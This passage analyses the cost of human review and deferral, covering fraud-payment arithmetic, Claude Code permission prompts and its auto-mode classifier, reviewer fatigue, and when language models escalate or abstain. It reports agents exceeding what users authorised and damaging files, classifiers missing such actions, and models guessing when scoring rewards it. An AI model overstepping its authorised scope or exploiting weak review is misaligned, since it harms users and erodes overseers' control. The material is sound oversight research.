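If a reviewer gives less attention to the two-hundredth case than to the tenth, each extra review makes later ones less reliable. This loss is the *attention cost*, a third part of the review price along with the review cost and the shadow price. Unlike the shadow price, it can arise even when the team has time to spare.

### Adding attention to the review price

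Suppose the payment system's team has enough time for every review on the example day and never turns away an honest customer. It catches nearly every fraud when it does few reviews, but its catch rate for the whole day falls by 1 percentage point for every 50 reviews. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and some real reviewers may not decline at all.) The system sends payments at p = 0.15 first, then those at p = 0.40, then those at p = 0.05:

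| Reviews in the day | Share of reviewed frauds caught | Saving compared with no reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | $4,750 |
| 656 | 87% | $4,945 |
| 800 | 84% | $4,780 |
| 1,000 | 80% | $4,000 |
| 1,800 | 64% | $80 |

A $4 review was worth buying for 1,800 payments when reviewers were perfect, but these reviewers miss more than a third of the frauds, so buying that many reviews saves almost nothing.

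Updating the catch rate in the rule isn't enough to fix this. At 1,000 reviews, the catch rate is 80%, and reviewing a payment at p = 0.40 or p = 0.05 costs the same as deciding it automatically, once the reviewer's mistakes are included. A system that charged only $4 per review would so stop at 1,000. But each of those reviews also makes the team miss more frauds in the rest of the queue, and stopping at about 656 saves $945 more than stopping at 1,000.

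The attention cost is the drop in the catch rate from one more review, multiplied by the total loss that the frauds in the queue would cause if nobody caught them. At 656 reviews, that loss is about $13,700. One more review lowers the catch rate by 0.02 percentage points, so the attention cost is about $2.75 and the review price is $6.75. The best deferral rate is then 6.6%, compared with 10% if the system ignores the attention cost and 18% if it assumes perfect reviewers.

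Hiring more reviewers reduces the attention cost if tiredness depends on how much each person does. With twice as many reviewers, the catch rate would fall half as fast, the best number of reviews would rise to 800, and the day would cost $1,395 less before the extra wages. But a team that can handle 1,800 reviews has 20 people, and another 20 would cost $4,320 a day, so sending fewer cases to review is much cheaper.

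### Permission prompts in Claude Code

In August 2026, Anthropic published data on how people review Claude Code's actions. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but rejected 39% of plans when Claude Code showed them a plan for the work instead.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, not because it's dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a sign of growing trust.

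Many users had stopped reviewing some commands. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to skip useful reviews along with useless ones.

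To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

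Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This steep decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, or 36 fewer misses out of 910. Most testers missed the command when fatigue could hardly have explained it.

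Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either. People who click quickly see more prompts, so unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command, the later group may have included more people who were careless from the start.

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command and less knowledge of what it would damage. Data from real sessions is consistent with that result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a language model graded the harm, and users who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

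### The lowest catch rate worth paying for

Suppose a reviewer approves every honest payment and catches a share s of frauds. A $4 review then has an expected cost of 4 + 100p(1 − s) dollars, including losses from missed frauds. Reviewing is cheaper than approving without review when p is above 0.04/s, and cheaper than denying when p is below 0.16/(1.2 − s). The two limits meet at s = 0.24, so a reviewer who catches 24% of frauds or fewer isn't worth $4 for any payment.

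| Share of frauds caught | Most a review can be worth | Payments worth a $4 review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $16.67 | p from 0.04 to 0.80 |
| 50% | $8.33 | p from 0.08 to 0.23 |
| 30% | $5.00 | p from 0.13 to 0.18 |
| 24% | $4.00 | None |
| 17% | $2.83 | None |
| 5% | $0.83 | None |

In general, the minimum is the review price divided by the most a perfect review could be worth. If reviewers also deny honest payments, the operator has to subtract the share of honest payments they deny from the share of frauds they catch. For a reviewer who catches 30% of frauds but denies 10% of honest payments, the difference is only 20 percentage points, which is below the minimum.

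A reviewer as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study would therefore not be worth the cost, even for the first payment of the day. Fatigue would reduce the value of a review from at most $2.83 to at most 83 cents, but it wouldn't change the decision.

Permission prompts take less time than a four-minute payment review, so their minimum catch rate is lower. If a developer's time costs $100 an hour and each prompt takes up a minute, including the interruption, a review costs $1.67. With the same error costs, the minimum is 10%. The testers' early catch rate of 17% was above that, but their later rate of 5% was below it. These minimums apply only to the most favourable cases, where p is 1/6. For a routine command with a one-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous, review by someone who catches 17% of dangerous commands saves less than 2 cents on average.

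The calculation also assumes that the system can deny a case by itself. If the only alternative to review is approval, even a very poor reviewer is worth $4 when the risk is high enough. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the risk must be above about 0.29.

### What the classifier misses

The 89% catch rate in the tester study was for clearly dangerous commands. An engineering post that Anthropic published in March 2026 reports a worse result for harder cases. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

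In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier caught 11 of the 24 out-of-scope actions (46%) and blocked 19 of the 52 allowed ones (37%). That gap of about 9 points would be too small to justify a $4 review in the payment example. The checkers in the other two products, Codex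 and Qwen Code, blocked allowed actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones.

This test was hard because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from certain experiments, and the rule was to delete only that user's own files. The user would normally know such a rule, but the classifier had no way to learn it. Anthropic's testers were in an unfamiliar environment and couldn't use this kind of knowledge, so their study may understate how well people review their own work.

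When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, Claude Code's classifier missed 8% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 2% of allowed ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated from the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The rules came from the test's answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. Even so, stating a rule in one sentence at the start of a task may prevent more harm than dozens of approval prompts during it, and takes far less attention.

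### When Claude Code goes back to asking

Auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action, and users can't change the two limits. The total lasts through the session and resets only when it reaches twenty. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

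This saves attention, because most blocks never reach the user. How much it saves depends on false blocks. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, it takes about 5,000 allowed actions on average to reach twenty blocks. At the 37% false-block rate in the test by Yang and colleagues, three blocks in a row would occur after about 30 actions on average. (Both figures treat the blocks as independent. In practice they probably come in clusters, because a blocked agent often tries something similar.)

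The fallback can't correct the classifier's misses, since an action that the classifier wrongly allows doesn't count as a block. Asking a person about every allowed action would do little better, judging by the tester study. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, or about 5%. They refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. Adding a human reviewer catches far fewer of the classifier's misses when the person tends to miss the same things.

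### Prompts that are hard to judge

People miss dangerous commands even when they aren't tired, partly because prompts often give them little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

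People did much better with plain descriptions in an experiment by Yan (2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions such as booking a ride or reading bank transactions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven but only 5.9% of the actions the task required. The difference of about 54 points is well above the 24-point minimum in the payment example.

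The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% can't be attributed to wording alone, because the experiments differed in many other ways. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, and a session involved only 18 decisions. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command, often among dozens of harmless ones.

Yan also found that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. It isn't clear why they were more permissive, and Yan recruited some of them later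 than the other participants. Even so, the result suggests that fewer reviews alone may not raise the catch rate.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be shifting their attention from approving each command to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, which may be a more effective way to review.

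### Rare frauds in a long queue

Lowering the review price can make reviewers less accurate even if they never get tired, because it adds safer cases to the queue. On the example day, 24% of the reviewed payments are fraudulent if the payment system reviews 800, 14% if it reviews 1,800, and 5% if it reviews all 10,000. Microsoft's reviewers found cases harder to judge when a smaller share of them were fraudulent.

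*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) summarises an explanation from research on visual search. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. As a result, they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Their underlying ability to tell targets from harmless cases stays the same.

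In the payment system, such a shift would save some honest sales but let more frauds through. Since a missed fraud costs five times as much as a wrong denial, the shift could easily cost more than it saves. The attention cost should include the effects of both a longer queue and a duller one.

### Long sessions in breast screening

The belief that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found a similar decline. Field studies are much rarer. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues identified four earlier workplace studies, and two found a decline. In one of the others, airport baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks did as well as those on the usual 20-minute shifts.

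Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then examined the largest set of field data so far, from 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. They found no statistically significant change in how many cancers the experts detected over 200 cases without a break. The share of women sent for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th case. Since cancer detection didn't change significantly, most of this fall came from fewer false alarms. The time spent on each case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

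The order of the cases probably doesn't explain these results. In half of the trial that supplied the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both sent fewer women for tests as they went on. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, also found that readers sent more women for tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

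The English result doesn't rule out a moderate decline. The published estimate is for every five extra cases. Compounded over 200 cases, it gives a fall of about 8% in cancers detected, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a fall of about 5% over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms. The two results are therefore closer than the labels "decline" and "no decline" suggest.

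For reviewers like these, the attention cost could be negative during much of a session. An extra case would help them settle into the work, making the next case quicker and less likely to cause a false alarm. Frequent breaks would then raise costs.

Fraud analysts may resemble these experts in some ways, since they can usually take as long as they need on a case and return to it. Permission prompts, however, interrupt people who are trying to do something else and who may have no training in judging them.

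### Simulating a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates what happens when a coding agent's safety system sends more actions to a reviewer who gets tired. The system gives each of 125 actions a risk score, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest run. The reviewer is always right for the first C reviews. After that, their reliability falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer is 60% reliable at the 45th review and 20% reliable from the 65th onwards.

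| Reviews before the decline starts | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the system sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that sends too few actions to a human reviewer lets dangerous ones run unchecked, but sending too many safe ones tires the reviewer, who then approves more of the dangerous ones.

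Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and acknowledges that safety peaks below full review because of this assumption. If the reviewer never tired, sending everything for review would be safest. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions.

The 64% and 72% aren't targets for a real system either. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125, or 66%, as needing approval or a block, so even a perfect risk score would send about two-thirds of them to the reviewer. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, the safest share to review would probably be much lower. It would fall further if each review had a price, which the simulation's calculation of the safest share omits.

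### Learning when to spare the reviewer

A system can also learn how much each review reduces the reviewer's attention, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, counts the cases the reviewer has already handled in a session. It uses that count and the details of each new case to choose between the model and the reviewer. The count goes up by one only when it chooses the reviewer.

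FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many decisions right as possible over the whole session. It therefore accounts for how a review now will affect later ones, although nobody gives it a figure for that effect. The operator sets upper and lower limits on the reviewer's workload. During training, a penalty that works like a shadow price rises whenever the workload goes above the upper limit, and a second penalty rises whenever it falls below the lower one.

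The simulated reviewers become more accurate at first, then less accurate as they tire. In one example session of 100 cases, a reviewer starts at 90% accuracy and reaches 100% after five reviews. Accuracy then falls to 85% after about 37 reviews and eventually approaches 70%. The reviewer does not recover during a session but recovers fully before the next one.

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four collections of images. They measured accuracy across all possible splits of work between model and reviewer, and FALCON had the best average on every collection. Its lead depended on how fast the reviewer tired. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, methods trained for the matching type of reviewer gave these results:

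| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best method that ignores fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

This suggests that tracking workload is worthwhile if reviewers' accuracy drops sharply as their workload grows, and matters little otherwise. But the tests favored the method, because their reviewers followed the same kind of curve as those in training. In the tests, every review was also equally tiring, and at any given workload the reviewer was as accurate on hard images as on easy ones.

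In another test, Zhang and colleagues took the curve for reviewers' decline from a study in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON again did best, but the reviewers were still simulated, and the images were slides of colon tissue rather than mammograms. The field data from England also gives reason to doubt that radiologists' detection rate usually falls that much.

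### Measuring a real team's decline

An operator can measure how much its reviewers' accuracy declines by planting cases with known answers, as airports do with simulated threats in baggage scans. It should place them at random points in the shift, so that fast reviewers don't see more of them late in the shift. It should also plant only a few each day, because making fraud more common could make reviewers more alert than usual.

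If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted frauds early in their shifts and 80 of 100 late, the decline is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Planting 400 in each period would halve that margin but cost $3,200 at $4 a review. That is less than the earlier example saves in four days by sending 656 reviews a day instead of 1,000.

If the test shows that the catch rate starts high and falls, the operator can shorten shifts, put the most valuable cases first, or raise the review price as the day goes on. If the catch rate starts below 24%, none of these will make a $4 review worth buying. The operator then has to give reviewers better information or different cases, or let the system decide.

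## Language models that decide when to escalate

In the systems described so far, a model supplies a probability and a separate rule decides whether to ask a person. A language model can instead read the details of a payment and reply "approve", "deny" or "ask a reviewer" without giving a probability to compare with a cut-off. The operator then has to account for the price of a review by stating it in the prompt, training the model to act on it, or getting a probability from the model and applying the price in a separate rule.

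If the operator does none of these, the model still behaves as if a review had some price. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams of people and coding agents, cites usage data in which agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. That figure alone can't show whether the agents escalated too often or too rarely, because that depends on how often they were wrong and what their mistakes cost.

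### The price a model assumes

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how readily eight language models escalate. They used records of loan applications, Wikipedia comments that readers might find toxic, hotel bookings that guests might cancel, and pairs of films that a viewer had rated. Each model first predicted what the people in the record had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

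To separate a model's willingness to ask from its opinion of its own ability, the researchers told it how accurate a simple prediction would be. A prompt might state, for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases. This is the model's implicit threshold, and it implies a price for a review in the same way as an operator's cut-off does:

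| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied review price if an error costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $44 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $19 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $15 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | Below zero |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | Below zero |

A threshold over 100% means the model would probably escalate even if the prompt said its answer was certain to be right. At the other extreme, GPT-5-mini acts when the stated chance of being right is little more than 50%.

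Model size doesn't explain the differences, because the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily. These results don't support the software-team simulation's assumption that less capable agents escalate more often. An operator that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano to save money would also unintentionally cut the implied review price from $47 to $9.

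These thresholds are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to escalation rates that sometimes rose and fell unevenly. None of them was wrong, because nobody had yet told the models what errors or reviews cost.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer how accurate it took itself to be. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, the model was overconfident. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated itself by 38 percentage points on one type of loan application and overestimated itself by 27 points on one type of Wikipedia comment. (The method assumes that removing the figure doesn't change how willing a model is to ask.)

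### Stating the price in the prompt

The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating. At that ratio, a model should act only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. The table shows how often each model made the right choice when the prompt included the accuracy figure:

| What changed | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
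| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning allowed | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first row is a poor baseline because it scores the models against a cost they hadn't been told. Comparing the second row with the fourth is fairer. Once the models knew the cost, extra reasoning raised the share of right choices by about 15 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Stating the cost without extra reasoning helped only GPT-5-mini, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The runs with extra reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

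The share of correct decisions about when to escalate also doesn't measure how much money the wrong ones lose. If an error costs as much as four reviews, acting at 70% accuracy costs 1.2 reviews on average, 0.2 more than escalating. Escalating at 95% accuracy costs 0.8 of a review more than acting. That loss is four times as large, but each counts as one wrong decision.

The prompt for a payment system would have to state two cost ratios, because a wrong approval costs as much as 25 reviews and a wrong denial as much as five. *Act or Escalate?* tests only prompts in which all errors cost the same. In its loan data, the lender's decision counts as the right answer, so a model can score well by repeating the lender's mistakes.

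### What fine-tuning taught the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. In each example, the model takes the accuracy from the prompt, works out the error rate, multiplies it by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result is more than 1. With 91% accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.36, so the model should act.

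After this training, the model made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on the film data, which was excluded from training. But the tests used the same six cost ratios as the training, and the prompt still contained the accuracy, so one line of ordinary code could have made the same comparison. The model did not have to work out how likely an answer was to be wrong, which is the difficult part of deciding when to escalate.

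When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. It still made the right choice about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans, but this is little evidence that it knew which answers were doubtful. At a ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so the model should act on any figure in the invented range. At ratios of 8 or more, the threshold is at least 87.5%, so it should ask for any figure in that range. A model that ignored the case and used only the ratio would make nearly the same choices.

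At a ratio of 4, many cases fell on each side of the 75% threshold, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned to use an error rate but not to estimate one.

This failure would be expensive in the payment system. If the model's accuracy were set at 80% for every payment, the estimated cost of approving one would be 25 × 0.2 = 5 times the cost of a review, so the model would escalate every payment it classified as honest. On the example day, those 9,800 reviews would cost $39,200, when the whole day should cost $15,600.

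### Paying a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses during training, can teach it to account for the price of human review without worked examples. The reward must assign a value to abstaining, which in an approve-or-deny system means escalating.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns q − (1 − q)L on average. This is more than zero when q is greater than L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

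L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 75% therefore needs a penalty of 3, and one of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that the incentive is the same if a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns t.

A small error in the penalty changes the threshold for answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, gives the formula but mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. A model that maximized its score under that penalty would answer whenever it was more than 67% sure.

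For the payment system, let 1 point be the $4 saved when a correct automatic decision makes a review unnecessary. A wrong approval loses $100 but also saves the $4, so the penalty is $96, or 24 points. A wrong denial has a net cost of $16, or 4 points. The table shows what would happen on the example day if a model with accurate probabilities maximized various payoffs and the reviewers were perfect:

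| Penalty for a wrong approval | Penalty for a wrong denial | Reviews | Total cost of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $32,900 |
| 4 | 4 | 300 | $22,100 |
| 24 | 4 | 1,800 | $15,600 |
| 24 | 24 | 2,000 | $16,000 |
| 199 | 199 | 10,000 | $40,000 |

In the first row, the score depends only on accuracy, as in most benchmarks. A guess then never scores worse than abstaining, so the model never escalates. It also approves payments with a 40% chance of fraud because they are probably legitimate, so the day costs more than with sensible automatic cut-offs and no reviewers. In the last row, the penalty is so high that the model escalates every payment.

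A fixed payoff for escalating also treats reviewers as equally useful on every case. To account for reviewers being better at some cases than others, the reward has to depend on whether the reviewer was right, as it does in learning to defer.

Kalai and colleagues tested how models respond to a stated payoff, without training them on it. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

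With no scoring rule in the prompt, the smaller GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the questions unanswered and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When one sentence in the prompt explained that only correct answers earned credit, it left 1.5% unanswered and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was correct, so the model had been fairly good at picking out questions it couldn't answer, but it still guessed when the scoring rewarded guesses.

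### Newer models on UtilityBench

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half of its 15,000 questions have an answer. The other half lack necessary information or contain a contradiction, so a model should refuse to answer them.

Lei and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer or a justified refusal. A wrong answer loses L points, where L depends on how much harm the mistake could do. Language models ranked the possible harms, and on a sample of 1,500 questions the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 people. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C points, because the user may then need help from customer support. The paper calls C a shadow price and sets it at 2 for its main results.

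If a question has an answer, the model should give its best attempt when its probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). For a mistake that loses 9 points, the threshold is 90% if a needless refusal costs nothing and 70% if it costs 2 points. The table shows some of the results, with an overall score that runs from 0 for the worst possible performance to 1 for the best:

| Model | Answerable questions right | Refused when it should | Overall score |
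|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.0% | 81.9% | 0.779 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.8% | 59.5% | 0.635 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly but came fourteenth out of 20 overall, because it also answered many questions it should have refused. A more capable model isn't necessarily better at deciding when to ask for help.

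Extra reasoning made all four models that Lei and colleagues tested with it more accurate on answerable questions, but also less likely to refuse. The overall score rose for GPT-5.6 Luna, barely changed for two others, and fell from 0.748 to 0.691 for MiMo V2.5. This fits the earlier result for Qwen, where reasoning helped only when the prompt stated the cost. When the prompt doesn't state a cost, a model may use the extra reasoning to justify answering.

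Four models were tested with different prompts. A simple hint that refusal was allowed improved all four models' scores, by 0.07 to 0.13. Asking them to consider the risk of each question first beat the hint for only one model. Operators would probably be safer stating the costs than asking the model to guess them.

The best model also depends on the price of a refusal. The ranking of models stayed much the same at prices between 0.5 and 4, but changed noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16 upwards, because higher prices favour models that attempt more answers. An operator whose reviewers are overloaded might therefore prefer a different model from an operator whose reviewers have spare time.

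These results apply only partly to approve-or-deny systems. Half of the questions in UtilityBench have no answer, whereas a payment is always either honest or fraudulent, even if nobody can tell which. The prompts also didn't state the penalties, so the benchmark doesn't test whether newer models take stated penalties into account.

### Keeping the price outside the model

UtilityBench also gives a reason to separate the estimate from the decision. When Lei and colleagues asked five models to report their confidence and ranked answers by it, the overall score improved in all ten comparisons, by 0.029 to 0.065. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information that was lost when they only chose between answering and refusing.

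An operator can collect that number and compare it with the price in ordinary code, as in Turan's simulated guard. If a shortage of reviewers raises the review price from $4 to $12, the operator can update the price without rewriting a prompt or retraining a model.

The number still has to mean what it says. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, tested models that choose from a fixed list of options in areas such as invoice processing and customer service. On 2,000 of these workflow decisions, one way of reading probabilities from the language model Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option at least 99.9% in 78% of cases. The model was right only 74% of the time. Recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 24 percentage points to 6. (Another AI model supplied the reference answers, so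 some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.)

The labels of the options can matter as much as the calibration. Jev, a commercial model, returns a probability for each option without writing any text. When Rafe and Das swapped the labels "yes" and "no" but kept the description of each option the same, about half of Jev's answers to yes-or-no workflow questions changed. Neutral labels almost eliminated the problem, so an operator could label the options A and B and put their whole meaning in the descriptions.

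Giving the model an option for cases that don't belong in the system also helps. In a test of requests to a virtual assistant, Jev accepted 31% of the requests that the assistant couldn't handle, even with a confidence threshold chosen to keep errors near 5%. Adding an "out of scope" option reduced that to 19.5%.

Choosing a threshold takes labelled cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system in which Jev judges other models' answers and escalates doubtful judgments to GPT-6. With 96 labelled examples for setting the threshold, it typically escalated 32% of judgments. With 384, it escalated 13%, because more data allowed a smaller safety margin. If each label and each escalation required a $4 human review, the savings would cover the cost of the 288 extra labels after about 1,500 cases.

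An operator with plenty of labelled records may not need a language model for the main decision. Rafe and Das trained a conventional classifier on each task's own records, and it was right on 79.3% of workflow decisions, compared with 73.2% for Jev.

### A second model before the reviewer

A second model can also check doubtful cases before they reach a person. On the workflow decisions, even the most expensive model that Rafe and Das tested cost less than a tenth of a cent per decision. According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which studies a cheap model that screens work for a more expensive one, screening reduces the cost of reviews if the screen costs less than the reviews it avoids. At $4 per human review, nearly any screen meets that condition.

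But the saving on reviews leaves out the mistakes that the screen lets through, which never reach the second reviewer. Suppose a second model costs 1 cent per payment, flags 80% of frauds and 20% of honest payments, and the system sends only flagged payments to perfect reviewers and approves the rest. For the 1,800 payments that the system would normally send to people, the costs are:

| Payments | People review all of them | Second model screens them first |
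|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at p = 0.05 | $4,000 | $1,930 |
| 500 at p = 0.15 | $2,000 | $2,085 |
| 300 at p = 0.40 | $1,200 | $2,931 |

The operator should use the second model only for the first group, which saves $2,070 a day. A payment at p = 0.40 still has about a 14% chance of being fraudulent after the second model clears it, well above the 4% cut-off for approval. The operator should therefore use the second model's answer to update p, then apply the usual cut-offs.

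The 80% detection rate has to hold for the frauds in this group, which the first model rated as probably honest. A second model trained on the same records might miss them too. If it flagged only 40% of them, the saving would fall to $150 a day, and below about 37% the screen would cost more than it saved.

If a second model takes over the doubtful cases completely, its accuracy on those cases is what matters, as with a human reviewer. Rafe and Das express the gain over using the first model alone as the share of cases passed on, multiplied by the difference between the two models' accuracy on those cases. The gain is zero if both models make the same mistakes on them.

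In the virtual-assistant test, a small model called this-that-model-1.0 was right on 86.3% of requests. Passing a quarter of them to Jev raised accuracy to 92.7%, so Jev must have been about 26 percentage points more accurate than the small model on that quarter. Jev alone was right on 91.3%, and the difference from the combination is small enough to be chance. The clear benefit was that the combination cost only 43% as much as using Jev for everything. The small model was built on one that had already trained on this kind of request, which probably helped it recognise the cases it could handle.

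On the workflow decisions, Jev escalated 39% of cases to Gemma-4-31B, and accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 74.9%, so Gemma was only about 4 points more accurate than Jev on the escalated cases. The small model did even worse as a first stage because it had to escalate 94% of these decisions. The combination cost 19% more than Jev alone and was no more accurate. These tests involved no people, so they don't show how much a second model's mistakes overlap with a human reviewer's.

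*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the rule for deferring to a fallible reviewer to a junior model that can consult a more reliable senior one. If the senior model is right 95% of the time and consulting it counts as 4% of an error, the junior model should consult it when its own confidence is below 91%. If the work of finishing the task alone counts as a further 2% of an error, the threshold rises to 93%, so a junior model that is unsure should consult the senior one before doing most of the work.

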